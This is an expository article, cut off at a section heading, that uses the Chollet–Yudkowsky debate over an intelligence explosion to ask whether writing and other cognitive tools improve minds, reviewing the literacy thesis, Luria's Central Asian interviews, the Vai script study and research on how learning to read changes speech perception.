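# Writing, notation and computers as enhancements of human thinking

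## Better minds or better tools: the dispute and how to test it

A cognitive technology is a man-made aid to thinking, such as a script, a numeral system, an abacus or a computer. People have made such aids for more than five thousand years, and use them to keep accounts and follow arguments far too long to hold in the head. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether these aids have improved the mind itself or only what a person can do while using them.

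The question also matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of improvements in which a mind able to design better minds does so repeatedly. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design machines better than itself. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts this history and connects it to a newer term, recursive self-improvement, which means a process whose improvements make it better at producing further improvements. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

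### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. He wrote that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few mentally demanding problems. He attributes the difference between that person and a modern engineer to books, mathematics, computers and other people. Chollet uses the term "externalized intelligence" for problem-solving ability held in tools, texts and institutions rather than in one brain, and he thinks civilization contains far more of it than biological intelligence.

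He then points out that civilization already improves itself. People have used better tools to make better tools for millennia without an explosion, and he reads their progress as roughly linear. The speed of this process depends on all its parts, so if brains improved, something else would become the bottleneck. He argues that no individual can build a superhuman AI, though civilization as a whole may, and that the AI would then be one more contributor to the work. He also argues that if brains mattered so much, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and they mostly do not. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, partly agreed with this last point, saying that intelligence alone rarely explains who has influence.

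Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term recursive self-improvement, answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky grants that human intelligence relies on tools, but disputes that this tells us how fast a machine would improve. People exchange ideas through slow speech, and nobody can copy a parent's knowledge into a child, so each newborn starts from scratch. An AI could have its tools built in, with a fast and continuous connection to them. Feedback loops can also run at very different speeds, as they do with neutrons in a fission bomb and money in an investment account.

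He also answers Chollet's point about environment. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, yet humans became much smarter than they are. A brain does need a culture to develop in, as Chollet's prehistoric genius illustrates. But no amount of culture has turned a chimpanzee into an engineer, so brains must matter too.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Human skill at Go is a clear case of externalized intelligence. It depends on a vast store of recorded games and on masters who train the next generation, and even a very talented beginner working alone could not reinvent enough of it to beat a professional. Google DeepMind trained its first AlphaGo program on recorded human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it had surpassed the Go knowledge that people had built up over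 centuries.

AlphaGo Zero is enough to refute the general claim that no single system can quickly outrun what a civilization has accumulated on a problem. It is weaker as a forecast, because Go has exact rules, simulating a game takes little computing, and the result shows at once who played better. Medical research rarely has any of these advantages. AlphaGo Zero also ran on chips and algorithms that civilization had supplied, so Chollet can count it as a product of the system he describes. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that Go is special. He sees no sharp line between Go and the wider problems people solve, because humanity had no aliens to learn from and also taught itself by a sort of self-play. His argument leaves Chollet to say where the line falls, but it does not show that there is none.

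A second example has the same weakness. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine poorly when only speech connects them, which seems right. But Kasparov had a lifetime of chess books and trainers behind him, so the game did not pit an unaided brain against a civilization.

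Chollet and Yudkowsky come closest to disagreeing directly over Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky replies by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers to work on, but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might then speed up only fifty times, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller and quicker tests. The figure of fifty is invented, but the thought experiment shows that the two disagree about how much of the delay in research comes from thinking and how much from everything else.

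In later interviews, Chollet has kept to the externalization claim, counting even a person's written notes as externalized intelligence, but his emphasis has changed. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that enlarging AI models has run its course as a route to intelligence, and that the field confused memorized skill with the ability to handle new problems. In another interview, summarized by the service Summify, he advised young researchers to look for systems that can improve themselves without constant human engineering. That advice is somewhat at odds with the 2017 essay, because if human engineers are a bottleneck worth removing, then what happens inside a mind does affect the pace. He could answer that another bottleneck would soon replace that one.

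Human history is relevant to whether an intelligence explosion is likely because it is the longest record of intelligent beings improving their own means of thought. If writing and arithmetic made minds themselves better, then improved minds have been producing further improvements for thousands of years without an explosion, which gives sceptics a precedent. If these tools improved only the mind's surroundings, the precedent is weak, because an intelligence explosion would change the mind itself. Chollet might say that this is his point, since civilization advanced without better brains. But that shows only that progress did not require better brains, not how much they would have added.

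### Where the mind ends and the tool begins

Deciding between these readings requires a way to tell an improved mind from improved tools. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman introduced the term "cognitive artifact" in the 1990s. His definition, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, covers artificial devices that hold, show or process information and thereby represent something, as a map represents a city. Norman described two views of such devices. In the system view, an observer looks at a shopper and a shopping list together and sees that they retain more items than the shopper could alone. In the personal view, the list changes the shopper's task but doesn't improve their memory. Instead of recalling twelve items, the shopper has to write them down, remember to bring the list, and read it in the shop.

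Norman, in *Things that make us smart*, shows how much a change of task can do. Two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, no digit can go twice, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Player A has taken 8, 4 and 5, and player B has taken 2 and 3. What should B take? Most people have to work through the sums. Now arrange the digits in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
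| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is tic-tac-toe. A holds two corners and the centre, and B must take the 6 to block the diagonal. The players can see this at a glance instead of doing the arithmetic, although neither has become better at calculating. Norman adds that the arithmetic version would be easier for a computer, so how much a representation helps depends on who or what is using it.

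The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins took the same view of writing. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, he argued that a person who writes something down and reads it later is using a different set of skills to do a memory task, not amplifying their memory. But he thought that tools do change their users. Skills that a tool often calls on tend to become highly developed, and skills that it displaces may atrophy.

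The most useful distinction for experiments comes from educational research. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separates effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* it, which remain afterwards as a "cognitive residue". Perkins (1993) described this residue as a spinoff that occurs without the technology. Salomon's example, in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, is a metronome. A pianist may keep better time while it ticks, which is an effect with it, and any improvement that remains once it is off is an effect of it. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages with the technology. If so, the same device can leave a residue in an attentive user but none in a careless one, and an average across the two will describe neither well.

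Some philosophers reject the boundary between mind and tool that this dispute assumes. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and sets off for 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, hears the same news, recalls the address and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed it as well, and that his belief was in the notebook. They argued that a process that would count as thinking if it took place in the head should also count when part of it takes place outside. They did not extend this to every book a person owns. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, consults it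 easily and trusts what he finds there.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected, in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001), that a close connection to a thinking process does not make an object part of that process. They later called the assumption that it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. Ink marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas thoughts, in their view, have meaning without such agreement. They also pointed out that human memory has regularities that a notebook lacks. For example, people tend to recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

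Chollet in effect sides with Clark and Chalmers when he writes "We are our tools". If he is right, tools improve the mind by definition, and taking away Otto's notebook is closer to an injury than to a fair test. But even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, one can still ask how well the rest of him performs without it, and what would follow if the biological part changed. The dispute over an intelligence explosion depends on those questions, however "mind" is defined.

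### Four questions for any tool

The distinctions above lead to four questions that one can put to any cognitive technology:

1. Gain with the tool: how much better does a person perform while using it?
2. Gain without the tool: how much better does the person perform after it is gone?
3. Transfer: does the person also improve at tasks other than the one practised? "Far" transfer reaches unrelated tasks.
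4. Feedback: does the gain make people better at producing the next improvement?

The pianist might keep better time while the metronome ticks, and somewhat better time a month later. The pianist's drumming might also improve, which would be near transfer. We would not expect the practice to help the pianist design a better metronome.

The gain people get while using a tool is usually the easiest to measure, since the same people can do the same task with and without it. Measuring whether they also get better at working without the tool requires a comparison group that never had it, because people improve at most tests just by taking them twice. Such a group is hard to find for the older technologies. Adults who can read have usually been to school and tend to be richer than adults who cannot, so a difference between the two groups may have little to do with reading.

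A mathematician who is helpless without paper can still use paper to invent a better notation, so feedback does not depend on the second and third questions as one might expect. This loop improves the tools but leaves the mathematician's unaided mind as it was, which is roughly how Chollet pictures civilization. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described requires the designer itself to improve.

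Many experiments report their results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a gain of 7.5 points is a *d* of 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. Effect sizes make it possible to compare tests with different scales, but a large *d* on a narrow test can come with little improvement on other tasks.

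Many of the experiments also involve working memory, the small store people use to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Most people who try to multiply 306 by 238 in their heads know the method, but they fail because they forget the first partial product while working out the next. Writing it on paper means they don't have to remember it. A tool that relieves working memory does not necessarily enlarge it, and only a test without the paper can show whether working memory has grown.

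### When one gain leads to another

Feedback needs a number of its own. Let the feedback factor *k* be the size of the next improvement that one improvement brings about, as a fraction of the first. Suppose a new notation makes researchers 20% more productive, and the extra productivity leads to a further improvement worth 10%, measured against the original level. Then *k* is 0.5. If *k* stays the same, the third gain is 5%, the fourth 2.5%, and so on. For a first gain *g* the total is

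*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + *gk*³ + … = *g* / (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. A first gain of 20% then works out like this:

| *k* | Second gain | Third gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 16.2% | 200% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | no limit |

When *k* is 0.1, the feedback is real but barely noticeable. When *k* is 0.5, it doubles the first gain and then dies out. A loop is self-improving whether *k* is 0.5 or above 1, so even if Chollet is right that self-improving systems are everywhere, he hasn't shown that none of them can run away. The total gain also becomes much more sensitive to *k* near the top of the range. Raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.5 adds less than 18 points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 160.

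The formula leaves out time. When *k* is exactly 1, each round adds another 20% of the original level, so if every round takes a century, the result is slow, steady growth, not an explosion. For a rapid runaway, *k* has to exceed 1 or the rounds have to get shorter. There is also no reason for *k* to stay constant, and it will fall if people make the easy improvements first.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* sets out similar conditions for AI. Models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring bigger improvements than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it runs. The second condition requires *k* to be above 1, and the third requires it to stay above 1. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will stop these conditions from holding and that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

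There is at least one recent attempt to measure feedback in AI development. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with code, with "substantial uncertainty" (quoted in Salvaggio). To calculate *k* from this speed-up, one would also need to know how much improvement in the models had produced it and how much it had improved the next models.

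## Did writing change how people reason? The literacy thesis and the Vai study

Writing is among the oldest of the tools that Chollet counts as externalized intelligence. Collins and Blot, in *Literacy and Literacies*, date systematic record-keeping to the city states of Mesopotamia, about five thousand years ago. Nobody disputes that writing helps people while they are using it, since a trader with a ledger can keep track of more debts than a trader without one. From the 1960s on, several scholars went further and argued that writing had made new forms of reasoning possible, a claim that became known as the literacy thesis.

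The literacy thesis claims that writing helped societies develop logic, critical history and science, and that learning to read and write makes individuals reason more abstractly. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a society may get better at finding its errors without any of its members getting better at reasoning.

### How writing might change reasoning

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt describe knowledge in a society without writing as a long chain of conversations, stored only in memory. Each generation remembers what still matters to it and forgets the rest, so the tradition adjusts to the present without anyone noticing. In Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, people around 1900 said that the founder had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler. Sixty years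 later, two of those divisions had disappeared, and people telling the same story said he had five sons.

British administrators in Nigeria wrote down the long genealogies that the Tiv cited in court cases. Forty years later, the Tiv insisted that the written lists were wrong, while the officials treated them as fact. Goody and Watt think neither side realized that the genealogies described relations between living groups, and that the Tiv had revised the genealogies as those relations changed.

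A written text stays the same, so readers can go back to it, compare it with another text and find that the two disagree. Goody and Watt argue that this happened in Greece after the poems of Homer and Hesiod were written down. Within a century or two, many writers were objecting that the inherited stories were inconsistent. Hecataeus, who collected family traditions around 500 BC, called the stories of the Greeks "many and in my opinion ridiculous" and offered his own versions. Societies without writing have sceptics too, but their doubts tend to be lost when they die, whereas Greek critics could start from the written objections of earlier critics.

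Writing also separates words from the person who says them. On a page, "justice" or "soul" appears without a speaker, a setting or a tone of voice, and a reader may start to wonder what the word means in general. Goody and Watt connect this with the Greek search for definitions, and then with rules of reasoning that apply to any subject. Aristotle, for example, used letters to stand for the terms of a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises.

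Writing lists may also have changed how people reason. *Cross-Cultural and Historical Perspectives on the Developmental Consequences of Education* (Cole, 2005) describes the schools of ancient Sumer, where young men trained as scribes. Much of their work was compiling lists, including one of 84 trees, one of 12 stones and one of 9 gods. People seldom have a reason to recite 84 trees in conversation, and anyone who writes them down has to decide what counts as a tree. Goody later argued that arranging words on a page in this way promotes classification skills that speech does not.

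The classicist Eric Havelock made a related claim, that the alphabet had changed the basic forms of human memory in Greece. Walter Ong, a historian of literature, went further than most. He considered writing "absolutely necessary" for science, history and philosophy, and thought people could not reach their full cognitive potential without it (Turin and Hanks 2021, *Literacy*).

The psychologist David Olson applied the thesis to individual readers. He argued that literate people learn to find meaning in the text itself, apart from what a speaker may have intended, and can then work out what follows from a sentence without asking whether it is true. Halverson's critique, *Olson on literacy*, lists three more things that Olson credits to literacy: prose explicit enough to be understood on its own, the ability to tell data from interpretation, and a vocabulary for talking about language.

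Plato worried that learning to write would weaken people's minds when they weren't using writing, whereas Olson expects it to strengthen them. In the *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth presents writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a recipe for memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that people who learn it will stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves, and will seem to know much while knowing almost nothing. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions and only repeats itself. Yet Plato wrote a great deal, and Goody and Watt doubt that anyone could have composed an argument as long as his *Republic* without writing, or followed it just by listening.

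### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

These arguments all rest on texts and the history of one or two civilizations. The first large body of psychological evidence came from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes* (Khan, 2014) dates his expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan to 1931 and 1932. The Soviet government was then collectivizing farms and opening village schools, and Luria hoped to observe people's thinking as it changed.

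In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes five groups. Illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves had little contact with the new order. The other three groups were women taking short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers who had briefly been to school, and women at a teachers' college. His team had long conversations with people in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the test questions as if they were riddles.

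An interviewer showed Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which one did not belong. The expected answer was the log, because the others were tools. Rakmat said they all belonged, since tools are no use without wood. When the interviewer told him that another man had left out the log, he guessed that the man had plenty of firewood. People with only a year or two of school usually sorted such drawings by category.

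The best-known question was a syllogism. The interviewer said that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that the islands of Novaya Zemlya are in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One 37-year-old villager answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the interviewer repeated the question, he said that he had seen a black bear and never any other, and that each place has its own animals. The interviewer asked what the statements implied. The villager replied that if a man of sixty or eighty had seen a white bear and told people about it, they could believe him, but that he himself had never seen one. A young Uzbek who was listening said that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white. The villager did not change his answer and said, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!"

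Luria concluded that people like this villager had not learned to use syllogisms to make inferences, though he added that they reasoned well about matters they knew from experience. The educated groups gave the expected answers at once.

The villager's replies can also be read as following a clear and reasonable rule about testimony. He will not vouch for something on the word of a stranger who has not seen it either, and he applies this rule consistently. His remark that each place has its own animals also applies a general principle to a case. But he refuses to treat an unsupported sentence as true for the sake of argument. He may have been unable to do so, or he may not have known that the question called for it.

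Even if Luria was right about the villager's abilities, the interviews can't show that writing made the difference. The people who gave abstract answers had been to school, and many had also planned production, assigned work and dealt with strangers on a collective farm. Luria expected all of this to change how people think, and he had no group that had experienced only one of these things. Literacy is also a rather unlikely cause, because by his own description many of the farm workers could barely read and the trainee kindergarten teachers had had almost no instruction in reading.

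Later studies had the same problem. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield compared Wolof children in Senegal who went to school with those who did not. The schoolchildren sorted pictures more flexibly, switching between colour, shape and use, and could explain their choices better. She saw this as a sign of abstract thinking and traced it partly to written language. But children do more in school than learn to read. For example, they practise answering questions from an adult who already knows the answers.

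### A script learned without school

Researchers needed a group of people who could read but had never been to school. Cole and the psychologist Sylvia Scribner found one among the Vai of north-western Liberia. A century and a half earlier, the Vai had invented a script for their language, with about 200 characters that each stand for a syllable. Scribner and Cole (1978) report in *Unpackaging literacy* that a man typically learned the script from a friend or relative in two weeks to two months. There were no professional teachers, and lessons usually ended when the learner could write a letter without mistakes.

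The Vai also used two other scripts. Some learned English in government or mission schools, and others learned to recite the Qur'an in Arabic, usually without understanding the language. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare adults who read Vai, read Arabic, had English schooling or could not read. Apart from the students, the groups lived in much the same way, so differences between them were less likely to reflect wealth or occupation.

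*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes the first tests, which were given to more than 700 adults. They included sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those on which Greenfield and Olson based their claims. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read Vai did no better than those who could not read at all.

This is strong evidence against the individual claim, partly because nobody assigned the Vai to learn the script or not. If curious or able men were more likely to learn it, the readers should have had an advantage even if reading had no effect, yet they had none.

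Scribner and Cole next tested a narrower idea, that learning to write makes people more aware of language. They asked people to define words, to say what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, and to separate the name of a thing from the thing. Vai readers did slightly better on a few of these tasks, such as explaining the grammatical error. But people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another, as they should have been if literacy had given them a general awareness of language.

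After a year of this, Scribner and Cole changed their approach. They watched how Vai readers used the script, worked out which skills they needed to do so, and designed new tasks that used the same skills but didn't involve the script.

The most common use was letter-writing. A letter has to make sense to a reader who can't ask questions, so writing letters might make people better at explaining things. Scribner and Cole taught people a simple game in which two players race counters along a board of eight coloured stripes, moving according to the colour of a chip drawn from a cup. The players then had to explain the game, without the board, to someone who had never seen it. They also dictated a letter about it to someone far away.

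High-school students gave the most information, followed by Vai readers, Arabic readers and people who could not read. Vai readers nearly always began by saying what kind of thing they were about to describe, such as a two-person race with one winner. They open their letters the same way. One farmer told the researchers that a good letter must first make the reader understand that it is going to inform him.

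Reading Vai takes another unusual skill, which is putting syllables together into words. The script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, although tone can change a word's meaning. Readers try out strings of syllables aloud, varying the tones and vowel lengths, until they hear words. Scribner and Cole played recordings of a speaker reading sentences one syllable at a time, with two seconds for each, and asked people to repeat the sentence and answer a question about it. Vai readers did better than everyone else, and advanced readers did better than beginners. When the recording paused between whole words instead, Vai readers had no advantage over other literate people, though literate people as a group still did better than those who could not read.

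Students of the Qur'an were better at remembering a list that grew by one word on each trial, up to 16 words. This task closely resembles how they memorize verses. They were no better at retelling a story or at recalling a list of words in any order.

Each group did well at what it practised, which makes it hard to attribute the gains to abler people being more likely to learn a script. If that were the cause, Vai readers and Qur'an students should have done well on the same tasks. Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy is better understood as a set of practices, each of which trains the skills it uses, than as a stage of mental development.

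In terms of the four questions, people gained something that remained when the tool was gone, because explaining a game face to face requires no pen. The gain also transferred to tasks unrelated to the script, both the game and the recordings, but this was near transfer. Scribner and Cole doubted that Vai readers would be better at communicating in general. They also found that some people who could not read scored highly on every experimental task, so even the skills the script trained did not depend on it.

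### Were the Vai a fair test?

In response to the Vai results, Goody argued that the script had too few uses to show what writing can do. Much of what Scribner and Cole observed supports him. Vai readers kept lists of funeral gifts and business accounts, and a few wrote family histories or diaries. But 78% of those interviewed had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. Vai readers kept their texts private, so they mostly read what they had written themselves. Scribner and Cole rarely found essays that examined ideas or tried to persuade. They accepted that their results did not settle whether reading and writing such essays improves logical skills.

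The Vai study shows that learning to write down speech and read it back does not by itself make people reason more abstractly. It can't rule out an effect of spending ten years reading arguments, but people who do that nearly always do it in schools, and schooling has effects of its own, including on IQ scores. The more the literacy thesis relies on a certain kind of reading, the harder it is to test separately from schooling.

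A weaker version of the thesis is an attempt to accommodate these results. Dawda (2006), in *The Literacy Hypothesis and Cognitive Development*, argues that literacy is necessary but not sufficient for certain abstract forms of thought. He believes that most critics have attacked only the stronger claim. On this view, the Vai results are unsurprising, because the script may have met one requirement for such thought while others were missing.

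But if literacy were necessary for reasoning in this way, people who can't read should be unable to do it at all. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005) tested adults who had never been to school and could not read, along with adults who had a little schooling. The problems had premises that were either unknown to them or contrary to their everyday experience. With minimal instructions, both groups answered from experience, as Luria's villagers had. When the researchers asked them to think of the premises as describing a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers by pointing to the premises.

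Setting the problem on a distant planet removes the villager's objection. Nobody has been there, so the listener can accept the premises as part of a story without vouching for them. The researchers took the idea from work with young children. In a related experiment, reported in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Harris and colleagues presented problems to five-year-olds as make-believe, which removed the differences between children with and without experience of school.

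A few words of instruction can't teach someone logic, so the unschooled adults must have had the ability already. Literacy is therefore not necessary, at least for syllogisms. Dawda could answer that he meant more demanding forms of thought, but syllogisms have been the main evidence for the individual claim since the 1930s.

The result leaves room for a difference in habit. An educated person accepts the premise about white bears without any mention of planets, having met hundreds of problems that require reasoning from what the page says. Scribner and Cole had similarly suggested that school gives people long practice in treating single problems as examples of a type. Such a habit can matter a great deal, because people who consider only what they have seen will find it difficult to learn geometry or test a theory. But a new habit of using an ability is a smaller change than a new ability.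 The habit may also take longer to form than the year or two Luria thought was enough, since adults with a little schooling showed the same bias as those with none.

Learning to read changes the brain. The Vai results are not evidence against this, because they concern reasoning, where the claim that literacy changes individuals is poorly supported.

### The claim about societies

Goody also answered that his thesis concerned societies over long periods, so tests of living individuals could not refute it. Nobody, he argued, would expect a script to produce a thinker like Aristotle in one lifetime. Ungureanu (2013), in *On Goody, his critics, and beyond*, defends him on similar lines. She points out that his detailed work mostly compares particular societies and finds differences of degree in how they run their religion, law and trade.

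Scribner and Cole had drawn much the same distinction. They argued that people may have needed writing to develop a way of thinking, but may not need it to pass that way of thinking on. Once some people have learned from books to argue in a certain way, others may pick it up from a teacher's questions or from talk on television. If so, a person who can't read but lives among readers may reason much as they do, and comparing that person with the readers will not show how writing affected their society.

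That protects the historical claim from the Vai study, but the claim then needs its own evidence, which is thin. Goody and Watt rely mainly on Greece, and they admit that their generalizations are tentative. Egypt, Babylon and China had writing too, but by their account the criticism of tradition went less far there. They suggest this was because reading and writing were more confined to priests and officials. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that writing alone was not enough, even in the cases they chose.

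The anthropologist Brian Street made this the centre of his criticism. He called views like Goody's the "autonomous" model because in them literacy is a technology that has the same effects everywhere. In his own "ideological" model, the effects of literacy depend on the institutions around it, such as schools, and on power relations. According to Ungureanu, some later critics wanted to drop the distinction between oral and literate societies altogether.

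There is also counter-evidence about societies without writing. Turin and Hanks cite archaeological finds that support thousands of years of history in the oral narratives of the Tsimshian people of British Columbia. They also describe a Dayak community in Borneo whose audiences consider one of its two kinds of sung or chanted epic truer than the other. So oral traditions do not always change to suit the present, and people can distinguish legend from history without writing. Goody and Watt had granted that such distinctions exist, and that rituals and professional reciters can protect a tradition from change. The Gonja and Tiv cases still show that an oral tradition can change without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens.

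Comparing texts also requires people to have several of them. The Vai could learn their script quickly but rarely circulated what they wrote, so they had little chance to find conflicting accounts. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein makes a related point about Europe, which *The list, the diagram and the syllogism* contrasts with Goody's view. Because copying by hand could not produce many identical diagrams and tables, she gives printing much of the credit that Goody gives writing for the growth of mathematics and the exact sciences.

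The two sides are closer than their language suggests. According to Postill, the anthropologist Maurice Bloch considered Goody's thesis Eurocentric and deterministic. But in *Literacy. A reply to John Postill* (2003), Bloch says everyone in the debate accepts that writing helps people communicate and store information, and that it can play a part in great social changes. He objects to treating the script as the cause, because the people who use it decide what to do with it.

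The points both sides accept are enough to give writing a part in feedback. Goody argued that preserving knowledge lets it accumulate, so that people can add to it. New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy* also explains his view that bureaucracy depends to a considerable degree on written communication, because officials have to manage people they never meet. Accumulated knowledge and bureaucracy both make further improvements easier. Neither requires readers to reason better than the villager who would not guess the colour of a bear, as long as they can find out what others have worked out and where it went wrong.

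## What learning to read does to the brain

The evidence that writing changed the mind itself is much stronger for perception and speech than for reasoning. As people learn to read, a patch of their visual cortex starts to respond to written words and to work with the areas that handle speech. They also learn to pick out the individual sounds in a word. Human brains can't have evolved for reading, because writing is too recent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates mass literacy to the last 200 to 300 years. Every reader therefore has to adapt brain tissue that evolved for something else.

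### From letters to speech

As people learn to read, a small area on the left side of the visual cortex starts to respond more strongly to strings of letters than to faces or objects. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area, and Stanford Bio-X describes it as between the size of a pea and a dime. One part responds to how words look, and another also responds to what they mean. People with damage to this area have trouble reading. In the 1890s, the neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine described a patient who could still write but could read only letter by letter.

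*The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) describes two ways readers get from letters to a word. They can turn the letters into sounds, which lets them pronounce an invented word like "lerm". They can also go from the whole written word to its pronunciation and meaning, which is necessary for "yacht" because sounding it out gives the wrong pronunciation. Brain damage can disrupt either ability and largely spare the other. Some patients read familiar words well but fail on invented ones, while others pronounce "yacht" as it is spelled.

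The tissue that becomes the word area already has connections that people use to match lip movements to speech sounds, and others that they use to name objects. Reading uses both. Ghuman and colleagues argue that this is why the word area forms in roughly the same place in everyone.

Learning an alphabet also requires noticing the individual sounds in words, which linguists call phonemes. Anyone who speaks English can hear that "cat" and "bat" are different words, but to spell them, one must also know that each has three sounds and that only the first differs. People have little reason to notice phonemes in conversation because they are paying attention to what the words mean.

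### Taking a sound off a word

Children get much better at separating phonemes between the ages of five and six. This could be part of growing up, or it could be because reading lessons start at about that age. Morais, Cary and colleagues realized that testing adults who had never learned to read could settle the question (*Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*, 1979). They tested 60 people from a poor farming area of Portugal. Thirty were illiterate, and thirty had learned to read at 15 or later, in classes run by the government, the army or employers.

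Half the people in each group had to remove the first sound of whatever the experimenter said, and the other half had to add a sound at the beginning. They practised on 15 examples, such as turning "purso" into "urso" (bear), and the experimenter corrected their mistakes. Some test items turned one real word into another, such as "uva" (grape) into "chuva" (rain), so people could get them right by searching their memory for a similar word. The other items turned one invented word into another, such as "osa" into "posa", so people couldn't find the answer that way.

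| Average correct | Illiterate adults | Adults who learned to read late |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a sound, real words | 46% | 91% |
| Adding a sound, invented words | 19% | 71% |
| Removing a sound, real words | 26% | 87% |
| Removing a sound, invented words | 19% | 73% |

Half of the illiterate adults got every invented word wrong, and none of the readers did. The readers scored about as well as Belgian seven-year-olds in their second year of school.

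Cary and Morais gave a harder task to twelve illiterate adults of similar background, who had to reverse the order of either two syllables or two phonemes. They were right 48% of the time with syllables and 9% with phonemes. The syllable results show that they could follow instructions of this kind, which makes it less likely that the earlier group misunderstood what the experimenter wanted.

Two later studies, which Huettig and Mishra (2014) review in *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind*, make it unlikely that the readers did better because abler people were more likely to take the reading classes. In one, Chinese adults who could read characters but knew no alphabet did about as badly on phoneme tasks as illiterate people, while Chinese readers who also knew an alphabet did well. Both groups had learned to read, so the alphabet seems to have made the difference. The other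 study tested elderly speakers of Serbo-Croat who had never been to school. Some had taken a compulsory reading course of at most a month during the Second World War. More than 40 years later, only those who had taken the course did well on the phoneme tasks.

This fits what Scribner and Cole found among the Vai, whose script trained readers to put syllables together. People become skilled with the units their script represents. Havelock and Ong thought that alphabets also gave readers a broader intellectual advantage, but Huettig and Mishra found no experimental evidence for that.

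People who still have a skill 40 years after a month of lessons have clearly gained something they can use without the tool. It is less clear how useful the skill is away from print. Illiterate people speak and understand speech perfectly well, and they repeat real words as accurately as readers do. They have more trouble than readers repeating invented words, which suggests that the skill helps with unfamiliar speech.

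A recent Brazilian experiment, described by Petrova (2026) in *How learning to read alters the brain's approach to spoken language*, also suggests that learning to read changes how people process speech. Mariana Nucci and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they heard a certain word in a story. Fifteen older adults who could barely read caught about 90% of the targets in their native Portuguese. In Japanese, which no participant understood, they caught 17%, compared with 48% for well-educated people of similar age. But the two groups had lived very different lives, and the researchers warn that poverty and poor health care could explain some of the gap. Well-educated young adults caught 75% of the Japanese targets, so age mattered almost as much as education.

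### What brain scans show

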